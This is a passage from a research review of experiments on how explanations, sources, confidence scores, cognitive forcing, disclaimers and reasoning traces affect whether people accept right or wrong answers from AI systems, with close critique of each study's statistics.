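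| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

With no explanation or sources, d′ is negative, meaning that people found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and the small change in d′ could be due to chance. Adding sources instead of an explanation made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

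People also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Right answers with explanations averaged 5.52 and wrong answers with explanations averaged 5.51, which suggests that the reasons given for wrong answers weren't visibly worse. Explanations also made people less likely to have a follow-up question. For wrong answers without sources, the share who had one fell from 65% to 28% when an explanation was included.

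To get the explanations, Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT an answer and asked it why that answer was correct. They found the results similar to what it writes when someone simply asks the question, but a model may still explain a wrong answer it was given differently from one it produced itself.

The sources helped because they were real pages with mostly accurate information, so they tended to contradict Theta when it was wrong. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, by contrast, citations raised trust even though they could not make the answers more accurate. People using Theta opened a source for only about a quarter of the responses that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who did not. People who open sources may also be more careful, so the pages may not account for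 the whole difference.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One response, about South America, answered "yes" and then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. This comparison rests on only three questions, because the contradictions arose by accident. Still, most people accepted answers that a simple division or a second reading would have refuted. They accepted 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, so they were hardly more likely to reject a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had none.

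As with interfaces A and B, which version is best depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and people got 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people still accepted its right answers and its wrong answers as often as they did with Theta, they would get 69% with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both.

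### When explained advice is wrong

The same trade-off appears in medicine. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 diagnostic cases each. The students estimated the probability of the diagnoses, received advice from GPT-4, and then estimated again. They earned more for more accurate estimates. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, and the researchers randomly chose which students saw it explained.

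Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. Among students who had been unsure beforehand, the gain was 13.8 points and the loss was 14.4.

Across all the cases, explanations were still a small net benefit:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

Khanna and colleagues report a net gain of 3.2 points, which is roughly the gain from right advice before subtracting the losses from wrong advice. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 52% of the time. But if losing a point to wrong advice matters more than about 2.6 times as much as gaining one from right advice, which seems quite possible in medicine, these explanations did more harm than good.

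Khanna and colleagues also used how far students changed their probabilities to estimate how reliable the students thought the AI was. When the AI explained its advice, students treated right advice as if it came from a source that was 88% accurate, and wrong advice as if it came from one that was 79% accurate. They gave right advice somewhat more weight, but they gave both kinds more weight than the AI's record justified.

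Explanations between people may work better. Khanna and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, in which explanations helped accurate information spread more than false information. People tend to give richer explanations when they know the right answer, and listeners find these more persuasive. Khanna and colleagues report that GPT-4's explanations differed little in richness between right and wrong diagnoses. If so, the students were relying on a habit that works with colleagues but not with GPT-4.

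Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) expected more persuasive writing to make things worse, and tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount, from facts such as education and study time. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

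None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy. Only the neutral explanation significantly increased how often people followed the AI. The extremely persuasive version seemed to have less effect, perhaps because people found it overdone. When Marusich and colleagues separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, they found that much of the increased reliance was on the wrong ones. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

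In these tasks, two students with the same study time, health and family background can get different results, so the facts that participants saw do not settle who passes. A student with no earlier failures who plans to go to university will probably pass, and that is a good reason to predict a pass even if this particular student fails. This is also a problem for the original hope, because an explanation cannot expose a wrong prediction when the reasoning behind it contains no mistake.

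Explanations may also both help and harm the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced its advice. The researchers counted how often people changed a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one. Their analysis linked explanations directly to fewer such mistakes. But explanations also made people think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the decision, and people with these attitudes made more such mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes, so something else may explain the link between the attitudes and the mistakes.

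### Why more trust is not the goal

Many studies of explainable AI measure trust instead of decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues observed that researchers rarely evaluated explanations by how well people and AI performed together on actual decisions. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies, mainly of non-generative AI, and found a weak correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability is associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would produce, so the average may not describe any particular kind of system well.

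Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations produce appropriate reliance. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, which don't measure whether people follow right answers and reject wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised people's confidence and their ratings of the responses, which could count as a success in a study of trust, but people also accepted more wrong answers.

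A good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and others, who point out that people may distrust a model once they can understand it, and that the value of such a model is that it lets them decide whether to trust it. If explanations worked perfectly and researchers tested them on equal numbers of good and bad systems, trust would rise for the good systems and fall by a similar amount for the bad ones. The average correlation between explainability and trust could then be close to zero.

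### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute that people are bound to over-rely on explained answers. They argue that people weigh, perhaps without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. Accepting an answer takes almost no effort, while checking it takes time and thought but may catch a mistake.

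A small formula makes the argument easier to follow. Let q be the probability, in the person's view, that the AI is right, v the value of a right answer, and k the cost of checking. Let r be the chance that the person ends up with the right answer if the AI is wrong and they check. If checking never makes them abandon a right answer, it is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × r × v > k.

An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's answer easier to check, but it won't do so if the task is already easy or if the explanation takes as much work as the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that most earlier experiments used such tasks or explanations. For example, reading an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as answering the question. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' point that an explanation tells an ideal decision-maker nothing new, because an ideal decision-maker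 can reason without effort.

Five experiments with 731 people tested the account. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the route was highlighted. Solving a maze that size takes much longer than following a line and checking whether it crosses a wall. When the explanation listed the steps in words ("left, up, right, up"), people did no better than with the answer alone, presumably because tracing the words through the maze was too laborious.

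The researchers then made mistakes even easier to spot by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw these routes accepted no wrong answers. The experiment was small and exploratory, but it suggests that people will reject an answer once they know it is wrong.

Another experiment varied v by paying either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking its answers can earn a person at most 0.2 cents per maze on average at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

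The formula also implies that checking any one answer becomes less worthwhile as an AI improves. If the stakes stay the same, a person has a tenth as much reason to check an AI that is right 98% of the time as one that is right 80% of the time. People may then accept nearly all of the better AI's remaining errors and still be acting sensibly, as with the 99% accurate machine that Schemmer and colleagues cite.

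In the maze experiments, however, the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw and every right answer with a valid route, which the original hope had only assumed. The results show that people use such flaws when finding them takes little enough effort, but not that a real AI's explanations contain them.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, anyone can follow a highlighted route through a maze, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI's answer is right.

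Computer scientists know many problems of this type, in which solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring for a large network may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. Computer scientists call a solution that can be checked this way a certificate. The check works no matter who produced the certificate or how, so Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning largely irrelevant to the decision.

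Most explanations don't let the user check whether the answer is right. If a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and shows that age and earlier arrests weighed most, nobody can tell from those weights whether this defendant will. Weights that match the user's expectations may reassure them without showing that the answer is right, and the user may explain away weights that look odd. At best, the weights reveal an obvious fault, such as the system relying on something irrelevant.

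Fok and Weld sorted earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. Their list has 29 entries because some papers tested several tasks. Explanations allowed verification in five entries, including the mazes and some factual questions, and in all five people and AI did better together. They also did better together in three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well without explanations, seeing just the AI's answers and confidence.

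The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld drew up the list after the results were known. It is not always obvious whether an explanation allows verification, so knowing which explanations had worked could have influenced how they classified doubtful cases. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, which makes a yes-or-no classification harder to defend.

Some explanations can verify only one kind of answer. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. A person who sees that the route is blocked knows that the explanation has failed, but must still find the right answer another way.

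The two accounts are compatible but lead to different predictions about effort. If people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, raising the stakes should make them check more. If Fok and Weld are right, studying an explanation more closely will help only if it contains something that bears on whether the answer is right. A judge who was paid more to study the weights behind a prediction of reoffending would still not learn from them whether the defendant will reoffend.

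Kim and colleagues' results partly support both accounts. The web pages helped by letting people verify answers, while explanations without sources mostly made people more accepting. But an explanation that allows verification helps only people who verify, and people seldom opened the pages. They also usually accepted wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves.

### Visual puzzles and LSAT questions

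Cohen and colleagues' experiments test both accounts, because explanations helped on one task but not on another. The participants were university students in science and engineering who earned money for each correct answer.

The first task used visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests, in which the solver must work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. In an experiment, 27 students each answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could change their answer at each step.

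| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they also saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. In a second experiment with 100 other students, 20 in each group, those with the AI's help got 53.5% to 60.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 24.6% for those without it. Explanations and heatmaps again made no significant difference.

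An earlier version of the paper claimed a general "persuasion paradox". The revised version drops that claim, and the LSAT results show why. In that experiment, 80 students, again in groups of 20, each answered ten questions. ChatGPT-5 answered six of them correctly. "Error recovery" is how often students chose the right option when ChatGPT-5 was wrong.

| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Error recovery | Correct overall |
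|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points, to well above the AI's own 60%. About 16 of those points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Explanations that were only persuasive could have produced the 16 points, but they should have led students to correct fewer wrong answers. The 8-point gain therefore suggests that students used the explanations to find mistakes, although they still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

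Both accounts can explain the difference between the tasks after the fact. To check a text about a visual puzzle, a student has to match each statement to the shapes, much as people had to trace written directions through a maze. An LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so they are easier to compare. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar. A heatmap shows which parts of a picture influenced the model, which does little to establish the pattern that solves the puzzle.

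The accounts are less successful at predicting whether an explanation will help. Vasconcelos and colleagues had given the kind of explanation used in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment as an example of one that saves people little effort, and Fok and Weld had listed those same LSAT explanations among the ones that do not allow verification. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and these helped students much less than ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same answers. Whether an explanation helps must therefore depend on how it is written as well as on the task.

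One possible reason is that Bansal and colleagues wrote arguments of at most two sentences and intended those for wrong options to be as convincing as those for right ones. ChatGPT-5's defences of its own mistakes may have exposed the weak step more often than those arguments did, as the original hope requires. But Cohen and colleagues did not measure how easily readers could find the flaws in either set of explanations.

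The LSAT result also comes from a small experiment. Each group had 20 students, and every student saw the same four wrong answers. Error recovery rose from 22 successes out of 80 to 38 out of 80, but other mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one is probably a copying error. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so it is unclear whether students with explanations did better than they would have alone.

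Cohen and colleagues say they cannot explain why the results differed between the two tasks. They used different models for the puzzles and the LSAT questions, and the explanations probably differed in quality too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the numbers. To test the accounts properly, researchers would need to rate how easily a reader could check each explanation before anyone used it, and then see whether people corrected more mistakes when the explanations were easier to check.

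## Interfaces meant to make people check

A visible mistake in an explanation helps only the people who look for it, so designers have tried other ways of getting people to question an AI's answers. Some interfaces mark doubtful answers, and others make it harder to accept any answer without thinking. The aim is to lower trust where the system is likely to be wrong and keep or even raise it elsewhere, not just to make people accept fewer answers.

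### Confidence scores and statements of uncertainty

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. A user with calibrated scores knows which answers to doubt before reading any explanation.

That knowledge doesn't always lead to better decisions. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gives a confidence score of 90% on half of them and 60% on the other half, and both scores are accurate. Ana and Ben answer the same questions alone. The table shows how many each gets right.

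| | AI | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions where the AI's score is 90% | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| 50 questions where the AI's score is 60% | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If Ana uses the AI's answer when its score is 90% and her own when it is 60%, she gets 85 right. If Ben is wrong on exactly the same 25 questions as the AI, he gets 75 however he chooses between his answers and the AI's. He gains nothing even if he believes every score and his trust is perfectly calibrated. Ana also needs to know that she is right more than 60% of the time on the questions where the AI's score is 60%. If she assumes that she does badly on those questions too, she will follow the AI throughout and also get 75.

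In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration…* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence scores brought their trust closer to its accuracy but did not improve their decisions. The researchers suggested that, to decide better, people would also need knowledge that the AI lacked.

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

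Even when every answer has a calibrated score, people's general opinion of the system affects which answers they accept. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked lay people science questions and asked doctors to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. They decided alone, saw the AI's answer and score, decided again and learned the right answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

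The doctors' AI had calibrated scores. When the doctors had first chosen a different diagnosis, they still switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Nobody assigned the trust levels, so doctors with high and low trust may also have differed in skill.

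### Making people think first

Other interfaces use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt the user. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) lists three forms: showing the AI's answer only after the user has decided, delaying the answer, and making the user wait before moving on. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that mental health professionals made fewer mistakes on written cases after training in common errors of reasoning, but that in another study medical students trained in cognitive forcing did not.

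Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the method to AI advice. They argued that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. An interruption might make them think about the particular case.

The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. They first had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, which a simulated AI got right three times out of four. Some people saw the AI's explained suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

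| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, although on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have added nearly 5 points overall, but the total rose by only 1. People must therefore have lost about 5 points on the questions the AI got right, though this is an estimate because the percentages are averages from a statistical model. Forcing seems to have worked partly by making people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

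People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not as more mentally demanding. The more people liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The benefit of forcing also depended on how much people enjoy thinking hard (their "need for cognition"). When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait made the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. The others did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

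Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-person study in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce the bias AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some people had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. They found this laborious and relied on the AI more once they no longer had to do it. Forcing may therefore increase reliance after it is removed, even if it reduces reliance while in use.

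Forcing is also hard to apply to longer work, where people judge a whole draft instead of a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging each draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

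People who were asked about assumptions overrelied measurably less than people who were asked to consider a changed step, but not measurably less than people who were asked no question. The group that considered a changed step overrelied the most. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the question about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no question. People rated the question about changed steps as more helpful, although it produced worse results.

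### Withholding part of the explanation

A partial explanation is a milder form of forcing, because the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared partial explanations with full ones and with none in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but they accepted the fewest with full explanations.

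This is some evidence against the idea that people think harder when they are given less explanation. The effort of checking may explain the result, as in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. If a full explanation gives people the information they need to check a path or a correction, removing part of it makes checking more work. Withholding part of an explanation may work better when the full version persuades people without helping them check, but that doesn't seem to have been the case in either task.

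### Adapting the help to the user's trust

If too much trust and too little trust cause opposite mistakes, the same help won't suit everyone. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore varied the help according to the trust each person had just reported. The interface added a few sentences supporting the AI's answer when reported trust was below 5, and one or two reasons the answer might be wrong when it was above 8.

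The reported reductions in inappropriate reliance at moments of low trust range from 9% to 38%. Inappropriate reliance here is the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to plus the share of right AI answers that they refuse, so it can reach 200%. It includes only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. The largest gains came with an AI that overstated its confidence.

They also tested the method with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group.

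| | No added help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers refused, when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions, when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Timing seems to matter, since supporting explanations that appeared with every answer helped less and made the doctors less accurate. A 10-second wait after the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low, perhaps because it gave people nothing to think about.

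People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the gains may have come from the wait. Some may also reflect differences between the people compared. The researchers assigned the groups at random, but the figures above cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the help itself could change who had low or high trust later on. When the researchers counted every case in which a person first disagreed with the AI, adapted help still improved results in almost all comparisons, but generally by less.

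The method would be even harder to use outside a laboratory. People had to report their trust after every problem, and they always learned the right answer, which ordinary users often don't. The researchers tried five ways to estimate trust from earlier answers instead of asking for it. The estimates correlated with reported trust at between 0.25 and 0.51, and none identified moments of high or low trust well.

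The method also treats high trust as a problem even if the AI deserves it. The calibrated AI in these experiments was right 71% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was arguably too high. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, 49 out of every 50 warnings would be arguments against a correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing people's trust with the system's trustworthiness, which would require a good estimate of how often the system is right.

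### Less reliance without better reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three devices in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the contents of two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. One group saw the advice alone, and each of the others saw it with one of these changes:

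- A disclaimer after the advice began "Remember to verify this information".
- Red or pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability, below about 37% for red and 61% for pink.
- The advice gave the reasoning but withheld the answer, so people had to work out which answer it supported.

The table covers the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

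| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

People accepted wrong advice less often with every device. With highlighting and withheld answers, they also seemed to accept correct advice less often, although those decreases could be due to chance. Highlighting mostly made people less willing to accept any advice. One problem with highlighting is that a word can have a low probability simply because another word would have worked just as well, which doesn't make the statement doubtful.

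Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance mainly by dividing the share of right advice people accepted by the share of wrong advice they accepted. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio by a statistically significant amount. The ratio can also rise when people merely become more cautious. In the earlier example, it is 1.33 for interface A and 1.15 for interface B, although people tell right advice from wrong about equally well with both. The disclaimer also has the highest d′, so caution alone does not explain its result. But the result comes from two LSAT questions and was barely significant.

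The disclaimer did not have this effect on the jar estimates. Withholding the final number made people less likely to accept both good and bad advice. Counting any move towards the advice as acceptance, they accepted 67% of the good advice and 57% of the bad, compared with 91% and 85% when they saw the number. They distinguished good advice from bad about equally well in both cases, with a d′ of about 0.3. They also spent nearly twice as much time on the advice, relative to their first answer. All three devices made people rate the advice as less helpful.

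The disclaimer's success is appealing because reading it takes almost no time. But half the participants finished the experiment in under ten minutes, and each saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore a warning that appears with every answer.

*PaperTrail* had the opposite result. People's trust fell, but their behaviour did not change. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built this interface for questions about scientific papers. It splits an AI's answer into claims, matches each one to evidence in the papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answer leaves out. They tested it with 26 NASA researchers, who edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other.

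| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Of the four differences, only the falls in trust and usability were larger than chance would easily explain. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, since the researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One wrote that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Finding out what is wrong with a draft and rewriting it takes longer than doubting it.

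With 26 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate change in behaviour. Their measure of reliance also counts how many words people changed, whatever the effect on accuracy. Someone who checked every claim, found one false number and corrected it would score almost the same as someone who read nothing. PaperTrail may therefore have improved checking without the researchers detecting it, or it may not have improved checking at all.

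### What an interface cannot supply

Choosing better between their own answer and the AI's can improve people's results only up to a limit. In Bo and colleagues' LSAT task, people got 36.0% of questions right alone and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. If they had picked the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it, they would have got 62.1%. On the other 37.9%, both were wrong, as in Ben's case, and people needed a third answer.

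An interface can show information that a system's text leaves out. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) displayed six traits of a chatbot, such as empathy and sycophancy, calculated from activity inside the model. In an experiment with 246 people, those who saw the display judged the traits more accurately after a ten-minute conversation. Only people without the display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

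The researchers scored people's judgements against the same calculations that produced the display. One participant ignored the display and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". Although the chatbot's replies read as supportive, this counted as a large error because the calculated empathy score had been negative throughout. People can evidently learn from such a display, but whether they should believe it depends on how well the calculation measures the trait. The experiment did not test whether the display helps people spot wrong answers.

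Interruptions, like checking in general, become less worthwhile as AI improves. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, interruptions kept people from accepting a wrong answer about once in every 25 answers. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the same proportional reduction would prevent about one accepted error in every 300 answers, and people would still have to stop and think at every answer.

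*Emerging Reliance Behaviors* recommends interrupting people only when the AI is not highly confident. This would save most of the effort, but it would let through any wrong answer the AI gives with high confidence. Interface design can make evidence about an answer easier to notice and use, but the evidence must still come from a well-calibrated model, a good source or the user's own knowledge.

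## What people do with visible reasoning

Reasoning models write their trace while they may still be trying things out, so it can contain doubts, abandoned attempts and mistakes that a justification written afterwards would leave out. Earlier systems did not provide this kind of evidence. If a model's trace shows more hesitation on the questions it gets wrong, readers could use it to tell which answers to doubt. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) adds that developers make models reason to improve their answers, so the text is not designed to persuade anyone.

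### What products show

Most users never see the reasoning trace itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of it. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down element that users can open. Some models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek R1, show the whole trace.

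A calculus problem from Palod and colleagues shows the difference between a full trace and its summary. R1's full trace contains a rule, the question "But wait: Is that property always valid?", a derivation of the rule and a line-by-line calculation. The summary keeps the rule and the result but replaces the calculation with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". It is much easier to read, but readers can't check the working from it.

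In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers found R1's raw traces harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries or post-hoc explanations of them. Yet other models improved most when trained on the raw traces, so text that is useful to a model may be of little use to a person.

### Judging an answer from its trace

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but the researchers expected most of the problems to be too hard for them. Each person judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

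Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that another model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates, as for interfaces A and B.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
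|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who didn't, and about the same number of wrong ones. If traces were only persuasive, people would have accepted more wrong answers too. The results for traces therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right.

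The paper also reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. These figures differ slightly from the ones above. Since half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted is

recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

This gives acceptance rates for wrong answers of 53% with the answer alone, 55% with the trace, 58% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with arguments on both sides. By these figures, the trace raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, but of wrong answers by only about two points.

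To support their interpretation, Palod and colleagues point out that people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more answers overall (64.5%, compared with 57.3% for the answer alone) and accepted more than half of the wrong ones. But people who saw no reasoning also accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The paper also measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Its introduction reports that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust significantly, but its results show that false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with a trace. A footnote attributes the 47.3% to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had limited knowledge too.

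People's opinions of the traces support the claim better. After judging each answer, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it. When they said it had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A trace that makes sense to readers may therefore make them less critical.

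People gave this rating after deciding about the answer, though, so they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed its conclusion. The same figures imply that people found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the traces of wrong answers looked somewhat worse, as they must if traces are to help people spot wrong answers.

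The experiment also had too few people to establish that traces help. The 95% intervals for the share of answers people judged correctly overlap, at 53.6% to 67.0% with a trace and 46.1% to 60.1% without one. The statistical tests compare every group with the one that saw arguments for and against, so none compares the trace directly with the answer alone.

### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 60.5% with traces. In the main statistical test, the two-sided group did significantly better than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). Given the nearly identical accuracy, a similar test might well have found a benefit from traces too. Even the benefit of two-sided explanations is fragile, since a simpler comparison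 in the appendix estimates it at 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

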